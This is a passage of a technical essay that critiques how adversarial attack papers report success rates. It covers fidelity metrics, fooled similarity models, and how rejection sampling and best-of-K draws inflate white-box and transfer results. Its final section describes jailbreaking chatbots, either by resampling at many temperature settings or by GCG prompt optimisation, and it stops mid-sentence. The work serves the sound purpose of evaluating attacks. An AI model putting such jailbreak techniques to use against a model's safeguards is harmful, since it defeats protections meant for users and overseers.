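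They also checked individual images, using 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original, including long-established ones such as SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network. For each attack, they computed the rank correlation between each metric and the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. TOPIQ did best overall, but its correlation ranged from 0.46 for SemAdv, a simple attack that shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, to −0.06 for cAdv.

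Some of this weakness comes from noise in the ratings. The 1,839 NCF images received about 3,050 ratings, fewer than two per image, and no metric can agree closely with such noisy averages. AdvPP gives a better test, with about ten ratings per image, but even there the best of the 15 metrics reached only 0.10. Automatic metrics were thus least useful on the attack whose images people found hardest to recognise as altered.

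Metrics that score an image without comparing it to the original have a different weakness. They give attractive images high scores, so an attractive image of the wrong object could score just as well. In the concept-based paper, all seven of these metrics rank NCF last and the conservative variant first, in agreement with the annotators. But six of the seven rank ACA above DiffAttack, although DiffAttack's images passed the same-item test far more often. On two of the seven, the concept-based images even score higher than the unaltered photographs.

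A multimodal language model could also substitute for human raters. Fazlija and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly the same instructions as their participants and had it rate each image. Rating all 2,966 altered images from a fully successful attack would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a human study. GPT-4o rated 95 percent of NCF's images negatively but only 29 percent of AdvPP's, and its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people. It is good enough to reject a crude attack but not to rank subtle ones, though newer models may do better.

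### Similarity models that can be fooled

The errors in automatic scores described so far arose without anyone trying to exploit the scores. Many attacks on text, however, use a similarity model as part of the attack. They swap words until the target model changes its answer, and accept the new text only if the similarity model rates its similarity to the original at ε or higher. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) points out that when such an attack succeeds, the error may be in the similarity model instead of the target model.

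One of his examples uses a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The model correctly inferred from "Two bearded men sit side by side" that two men are sitting down. The altered sentence described two women standing instead, and the model correctly changed its answer to "contradiction". The similarity model accepted the new sentence as equivalent, so the usual procedure would record a successful attack even though the first model had made no mistake.

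To measure the problem, Morris attacked the similarity models directly. He replaced at least three words in each text with their opposites and counted how often the similarity score still passed the threshold. He also ran an ordinary synonym-swap attack under the same threshold, and repeated both attacks across a range of thresholds. As the threshold is loosened, a good similarity model accepts many synonym swaps before it accepts many opposites. His summary score is the area under the resulting curve, rescaled so that 1 is ideal and 0 means the model can't separate the two.

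Morris tested two similarity models on nine combinations of dataset and target model. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder scored higher in all nine comparisons, though in one by only 0.001. Earlier studies had found that BERTScore matches human judgments of translation quality better. Matching human judgments on ordinary text evidently doesn't guarantee that a score will stay reliable when an attack searches for its errors. The exact values are rough because each run used only 100 examples and Morris assumed that replacing words with their opposites always changes the meaning.

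When Morris wrote, he knew of no field outside language that used a neural network as the constraint, but he expected the problem to spread. Croce and colleagues show that image similarity models have the same weakness. They used the NIGHTS dataset, in which people chose which of two pictures was more like a reference picture. One version of CLIP agreed with the human choice 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they altered the reference picture by at most 4/255 per pixel to make CLIP choose wrongly, agreement fell to 0.0 percent.

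A comparison should match attacks on a fidelity score that none of them optimised. Otherwise an attack can reach the target fidelity by exploiting flaws in the score, and the comparison will treat a spoiled image as well preserved.

Retraining CLIP on adversarial images makes it harder to fool. Two retrained versions of the same model matched human judgments 87.2 and 89.1 percent of the time on unaltered pictures, and 65.4 and 74.9 percent of the time under the same attack. It is unusual for such training to improve accuracy on ordinary images as well. But these attacks were all limited to small perturbations, so we can't infer from these results whether the retrained models would still give a high score to a picture recoloured by NCF.

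## Rejection sampling and white-box success near 100 percent

If an attack produces a different image on each run, rejection sampling can raise its success rate without changing its method. The attacker generates many candidates, tests each one on the model and discards the failures. This can turn an attack that usually fails into one that succeeds on nearly every input, so two attacks with matched fidelity may differ in white-box success only because one used more candidates.

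The MNIST attack in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with Probabilistic Perspective* is a clear example. The first version of the paper, by Zhang and Wischik (2023), described the method. A later version, by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, added a comparison with PGD and two other attacks.

### Drawing candidates at random

PGD looks for the image that raises the model's error most. The attack of Zhang and Wischik instead gives every possible image x a probability density and draws candidates from it, so images with a higher density come up more often. The density is proportional to a product of two terms:

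p(x) ∝ exp(−c·f(x)) · exp(−D(x))

Here D(x) is the distance between x and the original, f(x) is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the target class, and c is the weight on fooling the model. The first factor is called the "victim" term because it depends on the model under attack, and the second is called the "distance" term. An image has a high density only if its penalty and distance are both low. With c = 1, an image with D = 2 and f = 0 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with D = 1 and f = 3.

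To draw from this density, the attack uses Langevin Monte Carlo, which resembles PGD with added noise. It starts from a random image and repeats one update many times:

x′ = Π[x − (η²/2)·∇(D + c·f) + η·z]

Here η is the step size, z is fresh Gaussian noise for every pixel, and Π clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The gradient moves the image towards a smaller distance and a lower penalty, while the noise keeps it from settling on a single best answer. After enough steps, the resulting images approximately follow the density.

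Some of these candidates fail to fool the model, because the victim term makes failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. With c = 1, for example, an image with f = 3 still has about a twentieth of the density of an equally close image with f = 0.

### Selecting among the candidates

Zhang and Wischik therefore select from a large pool. For one original image and one target class, the procedure is:

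1. Draw M candidates.
2. Discard every candidate that the model does not assign to the target class.
3. Sort the rest by the probability that a second, auxiliary classifier gives to the original class, and keep the top κ percent.
4. Of those, keep the N candidates that the generative model of the original considers most likely.

In the first version of the paper, M was 2,000 and N was 100. In one illustration, which pushes a handwritten 0 towards class 1, 4,641 candidates fooled the model. Zhang and Wischik kept the 10 percent of these that the auxiliary classifier ranked highest, then displayed the 100 most likely of those, or about one in 46 of the successful images.

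Step 2 is the rejection sampling. The images that survive it are a sample from the original density p(x) conditioned on success. Their density is p(x)/P, where P is the total probability of success, and failed images have density zero. If one successful image was twice as likely as another before the test, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

Zhang and Wischik got their best results when f was a penalty from the Carlini–Wagner attack. This penalty is the strongest rival class's lead over the target class, or zero once the target is ahead. Every successful image has f = 0, so its victim term equals 1. The images that survive rejection sampling therefore follow the distance term alone, restricted to images that fool the model. In theory, the weight c affects how many candidates fail but not what the successful images look like. A real run has a limited number of steps and only approximates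 the density, so c will probably still have some influence on the successful images.

Steps 3 and 4 change what the successful images look like. Zhang and Wischik added step 3 because some images with high probability under the generative model looked poor, and the auxiliary classifier usually gave those images a low probability for the original class. Step 3 ranks the images but sets no minimum standard, so it keeps the best κ percent even if every remaining image looks more like a 1 than a 0.

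### The best-of-K success rate

Suppose the attack succeeds on a given input with probability p each time it draws a candidate. If the draws are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A test set has n inputs with different probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The average of these probabilities is the single-draw success rate. The best-of-K success rate is the average of the expression above:

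B_K = (1/n) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

When pᵢ is above zero, (1 − pᵢ)^K shrinks towards zero as K grows, so the input's contribution rises towards 1. An input with pᵢ = 0 contributes nothing however large K becomes. The success rate therefore approaches the share of inputs on which the attack has a nonzero chance of success.

For a Langevin attack, that share should be 100 percent almost regardless of how good the attack is. Gaussian noise can in principle carry the image anywhere, so the attack has some chance of producing a candidate in any region of possible images. If the model assigns one image to the target class by a clear margin, it does the same for all sufficiently similar images, and these form a region that the attack can reach. For the same reason, an attack that picks every pixel at random would eventually fool the model too, with an image that looked nothing like the original digit.

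The quality of a sampling attack shows up in what the successful images look like and in how long they take to find. Let E be the expected number of draws up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives

E = 1/p

At p = 0.3 a success takes 3.3 draws on average, and at p = 0.001 it takes 1,000. An attacker who keeps drawing will reach 100 percent in both cases, but the second attack needs 300 times as many draws. The four-step procedure needs even more than 1/p draws, because it makes all M draws to build a pool to choose from, even if the first one succeeds.

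### Why the inputs matter

Two attacks with the same single-draw success rate can have very different best-of-K rates. The table shows three hypothetical attacks that all succeed on 30 percent of inputs with one draw per input.

| Attack | 1 draw | 2 draws | 5 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 30% of inputs, never on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Succeeds with probability 0.5 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half | 30% | 47% | 69% | 83% |
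| Succeeds with probability 0.3 on every input | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

The first attack gains nothing from extra draws, because it succeeds and fails on the same inputs every time. The third has a new chance of success on every input with each draw. These are the two extremes, so an attack with an average single-draw rate of p̄ must have a best-of-K rate between p̄ and 1 − (1 − p̄)^K. The rate reaches the upper limit only when all inputs are equally difficult, because extra draws do little for an input that the attack nearly always breaks on the first try.

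Variation between inputs also increases the average number of draws needed per success. The third attack needs 3.3 draws. The second needs 2 on the easy half of its inputs and 10 on the hard half, for an average of 6. The first never finishes, because it cannot succeed on 70 percent of its inputs.

PGD is close to the first row, at least on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Going from one random start to twenty raised the network's error rate only from 6.8 to 9.6 percent. If each start had succeeded independently with the same probability on every image, the error rate would have reached 75.5 percent. The same calculation applies to repeated attempts on a chatbot.

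### The MNIST experiment

In the later version of their paper, Zhang and Wischik compared their attack with three others on MNIST. They ran each method for the 1,800 attempts described earlier, at settings that left about 90 percent of its images readable.

| Attack | White-box success |
|---|---|
| PGD | 25.3% |
| stAdv | 29.4% |
| ProbCW | 30.2% |
| Zhang and Wischik, with selection | 100.0% |

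The attack stAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The first version of the paper describes a sampling variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which appears to be ProbCW. This variant uses the same Langevin method as the new attack, but its distance term is ordinary L2 instead of a generative model.

Zhang and Wischik attribute the 100 percent success rate to rejection sampling. A single failure among the 1,800 attempts would have lowered the figure to 99.9, so the procedure must have found a successful image every time. We can infer very little from this about how often an individual candidate succeeded. Suppose they drew 2,000 candidates per attempt, as in the first version of the paper, and each candidate had the same probability p of success in every attempt. The expected number of failed attempts is then 1,800·(1 − p)^2000, which is below one as long as p is above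 about 0.4 percent. A result of 100.0 percent would therefore be unsurprising whether half of the candidates fooled the model or only 1 in 200 did.

The table leaves the rivals' figures just as ambiguous. ProbCW's 30.2 percent could come from the same chance of success on every attempt, in which case 21 draws would have been enough to expect less than one failure in 1,800. It could also come from a mix of attempts that always succeed and attempts that almost never do, in which case 21 draws would have changed little.

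Selection also affected the quantity on which the attacks were supposed to be equal. The third step of the procedure favours images in which a classifier still recognises the original digit, and those are likely to be images that people can read. Suppose a share r of the successful candidates is readable, and the filter keeps readable images λ times as often as unreadable ones. The readable share after filtering is

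λr ÷ (λr + 1 − r)

With r = 0.6 and λ = 6, this comes to 90 percent. A researcher who tunes the attack to 90 percent readability could use settings that produce only 60 percent before filtering, whereas an attack without a filter needs settings that produce 90 percent. So selection can help an attack by removing both the images that fail to fool the model and many that people can't read.

In the first version of the paper, Zhang and Wischik reported a "success rate" of 96.2 percent on MNIST and 86.3 percent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The test included only images selected because they had already fooled the classifier, so this rate measures fidelity. It is the share of those images in which a majority of five annotators still saw the original digit. An earlier attack, which generates images from scratch, had reached 85.2 and 84.2 percent by the same measure. Zhang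 and Wischik present that comparison for reference only, because the annotators were different people.

*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with Probabilistic Perspective* describes no repeated draws or filtering for PGD, stAdv or ProbCW. Andi Zhang published the paper's code on GitHub under the name andiac, but the README covers only the ImageNet attack. Its commands draw six candidates for each of 1,000 photographs at a classifier weight of 5, and it doesn't mention rejection or rival attacks.

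The ImageNet result raises a similar question, because the README doesn't show how the six candidates became one result. The attack had a white-box success rate of 84.5 percent at a weight of 5. If that is a single-draw rate, the attack is strong on its own. If it is a best-of-six rate and all photographs are equally difficult, the single-draw rate is only about 27 percent.

### Other attacks scored by their best result

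Some attacks consist almost entirely of repeated random draws. Mao and colleagues, for example, tried random noise on commercial services, redrawing it up to 1,000 times per image. The HSV attack, named after the colour scale of hue, saturation and value, could be run the same way. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes it as applying one transformation uniformly to all the pixels. With so little to adjust, an attacker can try random colour shifts until one works. If each shift has a 0.3 percent chance of fooling the model on a given picture, at least one of 1,000 independent tries will succeed 95 percent of the time.

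Other attacks try a fixed list of options instead of random draws. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, in *SemanticAdv*, attack models that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Their method edits one attribute of a face, such as adding glasses, a smile or paler skin, and adjusts the edit until the model makes a mistake. They tried 17 attributes per face and reported three success rates:

- "Best" counts a face as a success if any of the 17 edits works.
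- "Average" is the mean success rate over the 17 edits.
- "Worst" counts a face as a success only if all 17 edits work.

The table gives their results for four verification models at the strictest of three thresholds for accepting a match. The last column is calculated from the average, as explained below.

| Model | Best | Average | Worst | Highest possible "worst" if edits were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
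| R-50-S | 100% | 83.5% | 33.6% | 4.7% |
| R-101-S | 100% | 76.6% | 19.8% | 1.1% |
| R-50-C | 100% | 95.6% | 67.0% | 46.3% |
| R-101-C | 100% | 91.1% | 48.7% | 20.6% |

If the edits succeeded independently, the probability that all 17 worked on a face would be at most the average success rate raised to the 17th power. The measured rates are far higher on every model, so the successes must cluster on particular faces. Every edit works on some people's photographs, while several fail on others. Such variation normally limits the gain from extra tries, but it didn't affect the best-of-17 rate here because every face had at least one edit that worked.

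Qiu and colleagues write that they use the best result "as a fair comparison" with attacks that change pixels directly, and they count the choice of attributes as an advantage of their method. The pixel attack they compared it with, Carlini–Wagner, also reached 100 percent on all four models, so the two attacks tie when SemanticAdv is scored by its best result. A single edit chosen at random would succeed 4 to 23 percentage points less often than Carlini–Wagner. SemanticAdv ran for up to 200 steps per edit in its basic setting, or up to 3,400 for all 17 edits, while Carlini–Wagner ran for up to 1,000.

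In the SemanticAdv human study, participants saw an original and an altered face for two seconds and chose the more reasonable-looking one. They chose SemanticAdv's image in 39.1 percent of trials and Carlini–Wagner's in 30.3 percent, where 50 percent would mean that the altered faces looked as good as the originals. These results compare fidelity at equal success rates only if SemanticAdv gets 17 tries.

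### Is selection fair?

The case for accepting the 100 percent success rate on MNIST rests on three premises: a white-box attacker can test its candidates, a success rate should measure what an attacker can achieve, and the rival attacks had the same opportunity to select. The first two are fairly sound, but the third is a problem for the comparison.

A white-box attacker can run each candidate through the model before using it. The test takes one pass through the network, while making a candidate takes many gradient steps, so the attacker would not use an image that is known to fail. Selecting for readability is also realistic. Zhang and Wischik note that a person could pick the best images by hand, which is easy for someone who needs only one.

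The objection is that selecting successful candidates is justified only where the attacker can test them freely and privately. An attacker who has to submit each candidate to somebody else's service may run into limits or get noticed. Selecting candidates that fool a surrogate model also doesn't guarantee that they will fool the target. Every white-box attacker can test candidates, so the same argument supports selection for all four attacks in the MNIST experiment, including PGD.

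Whether the second premise holds depends on what the success rate is used for. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on the concept-based attack that even one successful adversarial example can cause severe damage. That is the right way to judge whether a classifier is safe. If an attack finds a readable image that fools the model on its 500th try, the model is vulnerable, but a single-draw success rate of 0.2 percent would make it look much safer.

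The MNIST result is informative for this purpose even accounting for readability. All of the new attack's images fooled the model and about 90 percent were readable, so about 90 percent did both. The share that did both is at most 30.2 percent for ProbCW and 25.3 percent for PGD. Someone choosing among the four attacks exactly as Zhang and Wischik ran them should choose the new one, unless computing time is a serious constraint.

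But ranking attacks serves a different purpose from testing a model. If attackers are allowed unlimited draws, almost any attack with enough randomness reaches 100 percent, and the success rate no longer separates good attacks from bad ones. Fixing the number of draws, K, can preserve the difference, but the result then applies only to that K. With ten draws, for example, the concept-based attack reached 97.8 percent instead of 100.

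The evidence for the third premise is weak, since the paper describes no selection for the three rivals. One possible defence is that the rivals couldn't have used it. Zhang and colleagues call being able to draw several samples and keep the best a key advantage of probabilistic attacks. They add in a footnote that deterministic methods may also vary from run to run, but because of other sources of error, not the design of the algorithm. On this view, selection is part of what makes the new attack better, and removing it would be like running PGD without its gradient.

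This defence works for an attack that gives the same image every time, although the attacker could still vary a setting and keep the best result, much as SemanticAdv does with its attributes. It is less convincing for PGD, which starts from a random point. The results of Mądry and colleagues suggest that extra starts wouldn't have helped PGD much, but they tested a different version of the attack with different settings, and it would have been easy to check whether extra starts helped here. If ProbCW is a sampling attack, as its name suggests, the defence fails for it too, because ProbCW can then draw new candidates as easily as the new attack can.

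The 2025 paper's comparison is fairer in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues gave ten draws to both the concept-based attack and ProbAttack. The number of draws therefore can't explain a difference between those two. They list no such allowance for DiffAttack or ACA, but they do list ten colour samples for NCF, which may serve a similar purpose.

How much the missing allowance matters depends on what the MNIST table is meant to show. The table is good evidence that the new attack, together with its selection procedure, can fool this classifier with mostly readable digits. Zhang and Wischik also want to show that a learned distance is better than a geometric one because it leaves more images that both preserve the digit and fool the model. But the table doesn't show how much of the gap between 30.2 and 100 percent comes from the learned distance and how much comes from drawing again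 after each failure. Running ProbCW through the same four steps, with the same M, would separate the two effects.

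## How the number of samples changes the ranking

Zhang and colleagues also ran their concept-based attack (ICLR 2026) with fewer candidates, which shows more directly how much repeated draws contribute. The attack beats DiffAttack, its closest rival, by more than 13 points with ten candidates per attempt, but is slightly behind with one.

### The experiment

This section uses the same experiment as the same-item scores, with 780 attempts per attack (26 objects, each with 30 target classes). The objects included seven dogs, a teapot and a toy robot. An attempt was a white-box success if ResNet-50 ranked the target class first among its 1,000 classes.

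Two of the attacks, the concept-based attack and its predecessor ProbAttack, are random. Both start from noise and remove it over 250 steps while pushing the image towards the target class, with a weight of 30 on fooling the model. The main difference is that ProbAttack's image generator learned from one picture of the object, while the concept-based attack's learned from 30. Zhang and colleagues made the larger set by expanding a few photographs of each object with a second image generator, using GPT-4o to write prompts for new poses, viewpoints and backgrounds.

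Besides the main test with ten candidates per attempt, Zhang and colleagues ran both random attacks with one and five.

### One, five and ten candidates

The table compares the measured white-box success rates with those predicted by the best-of-K formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the measured rate with one candidate. The predictions assume that all 780 attempts are equally hard.

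| Candidates | ProbAttack, measured | ProbAttack, predicted | Concept-based, measured | Concept-based, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.03% | – | 81.41% | – |
| 5 | 50.38% | 77.9% | 96.28% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 59.23% | 95.1% | 97.82% | 100.0% |

Both attacks succeed less often than the formula predicts. With ten candidates, ProbAttack's success rate is 36 points below the prediction. For the concept-based attack with five candidates, the formula predicts less than one failure in 780 attempts, but 29 attempts failed. With ten candidates, 17 still failed.

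The likely reason is that some attempts are much harder than others. The target classes include four dog breeds (Chihuahua, papillon, collie and basenji), and getting a classifier to label a real dog a collie is presumably easier than getting it to label a teapot a great white shark. Dependence between draws is a less likely explanation, because each candidate starts from fresh noise.

The measured rates fit this account. With five candidates, 387 of ProbAttack's attempts failed. If each further candidate had a 26 percent chance of success, about 300 of these attempts would have succeeded with five more. Only 69 did, which corresponds to a chance of about 4 percent per candidate. The rate was lower because most of the easy attempts had already succeeded, leaving the hard ones.

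A simple model of this variation fits the data well. Suppose that the chance of success per candidate differs between attempts and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, the expected best-of-K rate is

1 − [b/(a + b)] · [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] · … · [(b + K − 1)/(a + b + K − 1)]

Setting a to about 0.32 and b to about 0.90 reproduces ProbAttack's success rates with one and five candidates. The same values predict 59.5 percent with ten candidates, close to the measured 59.2. In this model, about 22 percent of attempts have less than a 1 percent chance of success per candidate, so even ten candidates hardly help.

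### The lead over DiffAttack

DiffAttack succeeded in 84.23 percent of attempts. The concept-based attack beats that rate by 13.6 points (106 of 780 images) with ten candidates, but trails it by 2.8 points (22 images) with one.

That deficit is too small to establish which attack is better with a single try. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval would run from a deficit of 6.6 points to a lead of 0.9. The same 26 objects recur throughout the experiment, so the uncertainty about how the attacks would compare on new objects is probably larger. The 13.6-point lead is nearly ten times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance, but it compares ten tries of one attack with one run of another.

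Zhang and colleagues could have estimated the single-draw success rate more precisely without generating more images. They already had ten candidates for each attempt, so they could have averaged the success rate over all 7,800 images instead of using one candidate from each attempt.

DiffAttack's success rate with ten tries is unknown. DiffAttack uses a sampler called DDIM, which normally adds no fresh noise, so rerunning it with the same settings should give nearly the same image. To get different images, an attacker would have to vary something, such as the step size. To tie with the concept-based attack, DiffAttack would have to succeed within nine more tries on 106 of the 123 attempts it failed. That would be hard if those attempts are as difficult as the ones ProbAttack kept failing.

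Zhang and colleagues also ran the ten-candidate comparison with four other surrogates:

| Surrogate | DiffAttack | Concept-based, ten candidates | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 91.92% | 97.31% | 5.4 points |
| ViT-Base | 81.41% | 85.51% | 4.1 points |
| ConvNeXt | 83.59% | 94.74% | 11.2 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 81.79% | 94.23% | 12.4 points |

The concept-based attack leads in every comparison, but each lead is smaller than the 16.4 points it lost on ResNet-50 when the number of candidates fell from ten to one. If the loss were similar on the other surrogates, DiffAttack would lead on all four. Without single-candidate results for those models, we can't conclude from the table that the concept-based attack is stronger per try.

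### The lead over ProbAttack

The comparison between the two random attacks is much more robust to the number of samples. When both attacks draw the same number of candidates, the concept-based attack's success rate is higher than ProbAttack's by 55.4 points with one candidate, 45.9 with five and 38.6 with ten. It succeeds more often with one candidate than ProbAttack does with ten, so extra draws can't explain its advantage.

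The concept-based attack's lead shrinks as the number of candidates, K, grows because its success rate is already close to 100 percent. A reader who saw only the ten-candidate results would underestimate how much better its individual candidates are. If the beta model still held far beyond the measured range, ProbAttack would need about 120 candidates to match the concept-based attack's success rate with one.

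To check whether a more varied set of pictures explains the improvement, Zhang and colleagues estimated the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the distribution of pictures that show the object and the distribution of pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. Replacing one picture with 30 lowered the estimate for all 26 objects, though for four of them the spread across target classes was larger than the average reduction. The estimates agree with the success rates, but they don't show whether 30 real photographs would work as well as the synthetic pictures, or whether ten would have been enough.

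### Choosing among successful candidates

Each candidate from the concept-based attack has an 81 percent chance of success, so ten draws produce about eight successful images on average, and only one is selected. The conservative and aggressive rules described earlier break ties between candidates for which ResNet-50 ranks the target class equally high.

Suppose the model ranks the target class first for four candidate images, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. The conservative rule keeps the image at 0.35, which barely fools the model, and the aggressive rule keeps the one at 0.99. Either image counts as one success. The rules only break ties, so neither can replace a success with a failure, and the white-box success rate is 97.82 percent under both.

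The aggressive images transferred about three times as often as the conservative ones. On ResNet-152, a deeper network from the same family as the surrogate, the target class ranked in the top five for 22 conservative images (2.82 percent) and 68 aggressive images (8.72 percent). On DenseNet-161, the rates were 3.85 percent for conservative images and 11.54 percent for aggressive ones.

The same attack with the same white-box success rate can thus transfer about three times as often under one selection rule as under the other. Two attacks with equal white-box success, whether 98 or 100 percent, may differ just as much in how often they transfer. White-box success measures whether an image crossed the boundary into the target class, but not how far past it the image went. Images that go further are more likely to fool a model whose boundary lies elsewhere.

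The aggressive version transfers better, but annotators in the user study accepted 88 percent of its images as showing the same item, compared with 97 percent for the conservative version. The selection rule therefore works like an attack hyperparameter that trades same-item score against transfer success. The aggressive version beats DiffAttack on same-item score, white-box success and average transfer success. The conservative version has a higher same-item score than DiffAttack but lower transfer success, so neither is better on both measures.

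Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for transfer transfer much better than theirs. Such attacks often add clear features of the target class to the picture, which several classifiers will then recognise. Adding parts of a hamster would defeat the purpose of an attack that must preserve a particular dog. That is a good reason to accept low transfer, but the white-box rate is still no substitute for measuring it.

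### More candidates can reduce transfer

Under the conservative rule, drawing more candidates makes the concept-based attack transfer less well. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a very lenient test, in which a transfer attempt succeeds if the target class is among the 100 highest-ranked classes. The transfer column below is an average over eight models, three of which have defences.

| Attack | White-box success | Top-100 transfer success |
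|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, 1 candidate | 81.4% | 32.4% |
| Concept-based, 5 candidates, conservative | 96.3% | 26.6% |
| Concept-based, 10 candidates, conservative | 97.8% | 25.0% |
| Concept-based, 10 candidates, aggressive | 97.8% | 37.5% |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 29.6% |

The two rules give the same result when there is only one candidate. With more candidates, there are more successful images to choose from, and the conservative rule selects one closer to the boundary. Each extra candidate can raise white-box success while making the chosen image less likely to fool another model.

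As a result, the ranking against DiffAttack flips on both measures. With one candidate, the concept-based attack is slightly behind on white-box success and slightly ahead on average transfer, though it wins on only five of the eight models. With ten candidates and the conservative rule, it is well ahead on white-box success but behind on transfer, where it loses on seven of the eight models.

ProbAttack behaves differently, with its average top-100 transfer success rising from 18.3 percent with one candidate to 19.6 percent with five and 21.6 percent with ten. Zhang and colleagues explain that its candidates usually differ in how highly they rank the target class, so the attack rarely has to choose between tied candidates. Extra candidates therefore mostly help it find an image that gets closer to the target class or reaches it.

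The number of candidates also changes fidelity. For ProbAttack, average CLIP similarity to the original falls from 0.895 with one candidate to 0.858 with ten. For the concept-based attack under the conservative rule, it rises from 0.818 to 0.828. Two attacks matched on fidelity at one number of candidates may therefore not match at another. The user study covers only the ten-candidate images, so the human scores can't show which attack preserves the object better with one candidate.

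### Top-1, top-5 and top-100 scoring

The definition of a transfer success matters as much as the number of candidates. An early version of the paper used the top-100 test in its main table because top-1 transfer was very low for every attack. The current version reports top-5 in the main text and top-1 and top-10 in an appendix. The table gives averages over the same eight models, with ten candidates for ProbAttack and the concept-based attack. The last row shows how often a random ordering of the 1,000 classes would succeed.

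| Attack | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 1.1% | 4.1% | 29.6% |
| ProbAttack | 0.4% | 2.5% | 21.6% |
| Concept-based, conservative | 0.1% | 1.8% | 25.0% |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 1.5% | 6.1% | 37.5% |
| Random ordering | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10.0% |

The conservative version had a white-box success rate of 97.8 percent, but it made another model choose the target class (top-1 transfer) in only 7 of 6,240 trials, about what a random ordering would give. The aggressive version had 95 such successes and DiffAttack had 66, so even the best attack rarely transferred by this measure.

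The conservative version's ranking against ProbAttack also depends on the cut-off. It is behind on top-1 and top-5 but ahead on top-100, so whether it looks like an improvement in transfer depends on which results a paper reports. Matching K doesn't prevent this, since both comparisons already use ten candidates. The aggressive version leads at every cut-off in the table.

Top-100 rates also greatly overstate an attack's success. NCF reached the target class on ResNet-50 in only 1.15 percent of attempts, yet its average top-100 transfer success was 14.5 percent. Chance would account for most of that, and a classifier that ranks the target class 90th has not made the mistake the attacker wanted. Top-100 rates are still useful for detecting small shifts towards the target, because top-1 successes are too rare to distinguish most of the attacks.

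### Computing time

The concept-based attack is also much more expensive. All times are for one NVIDIA H100, a high-end data-centre processor.

| Attack | Preparation per object | Generation per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | none | 12 seconds |
| ACA | none | 20 seconds |
| NCF | none | 30 seconds |
| ProbAttack | 20 minutes of fine-tuning | 75 seconds |
| Concept-based | 20 minutes to expand the picture set, 8 hours of fine-tuning | 75 seconds |

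Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the 75 seconds cover one candidate or all ten. The code that Zhang and Wischik published for the single-image attack generates one image per call, which suggests the time may be for one candidate, but the later experiments could have generated candidates in batches. If the time is per candidate, each finished image took 750 seconds to generate.

The full set of 780 images would take DiffAttack about 2.6 hours. The concept-based attack would need about 233 hours if 75 seconds covers all ten candidates, and about 379 hours if it covers only one. Fine-tuning accounts for most of those hours in both cases. It happens once per object, so an attacker who wanted thousands of images of the same object would spend less time per image.

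The concept-based attack's extra computing time doesn't seem to explain its lead over ProbAttack. With the same total time, ProbAttack could draw about 138 candidates per attempt if the 75 seconds is read as the lower computing time, or about 23 if it is read as the higher one. Under the beta model, its success rate would then be about 82 or 69 percent, still well below 97.8 percent. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from a curve measured only up to ten candidates. The same calculation isn't possible for DiffAttack. It could run roughly 90 to 150 times in the time the concept-based attack takes per attempt, but no results show how much it would gain from running with varied settings.

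## One attempt against many attempts on language models

The number of tries matters even more for attacks on chatbots, because the model's output is itself random. A language model picks each word at random, favoring the likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature zero, the model gives nearly the same response every time. At higher temperatures, someone who sends the same request 50 times can get 50 different responses, so even an attack that never changes its prompt can have many chances to succeed.

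A jailbreak is an attack that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers test jailbreaks on a list of harmful requests, and a judge decides which responses count as successes. The judge may be a person, another language model or a program that looks for refusal phrases. The success rate is the share of requests that get at least one successful response, so it depends on how many responses the judge sees for each request.

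### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability in a wider population, much as a survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. Three things define that probability: what counts as success, which population the requests come from, and the conditions of the attack, including how several tries combine into one verdict. Two success rates can show which attack is better only if they meet two requirements:

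- The two probabilities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence.
- Each rate measures its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity.

A drug trial would fail the first requirement if it compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Enrolling more patients would only give more precise estimates of two different things. The number of tries in a jailbreak study plays the same role as the number of years in the drug trial.

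### 392 responses against one

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced the jailbreak Generation Exploitation. It leaves the request unchanged and varies only the settings that control the model's random choices. On the chatbot Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, a white-box attack that adjusts the prompt over 500 gradient-guided steps. They concluded that their method was more effective.

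For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses. A scoring model selected the most promising one, and the judge evaluated only that response. GCG drew one response per request, from its final prompt. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 success rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a single-draw success rate.

That difference can produce almost any gap. If each response to a request has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses is

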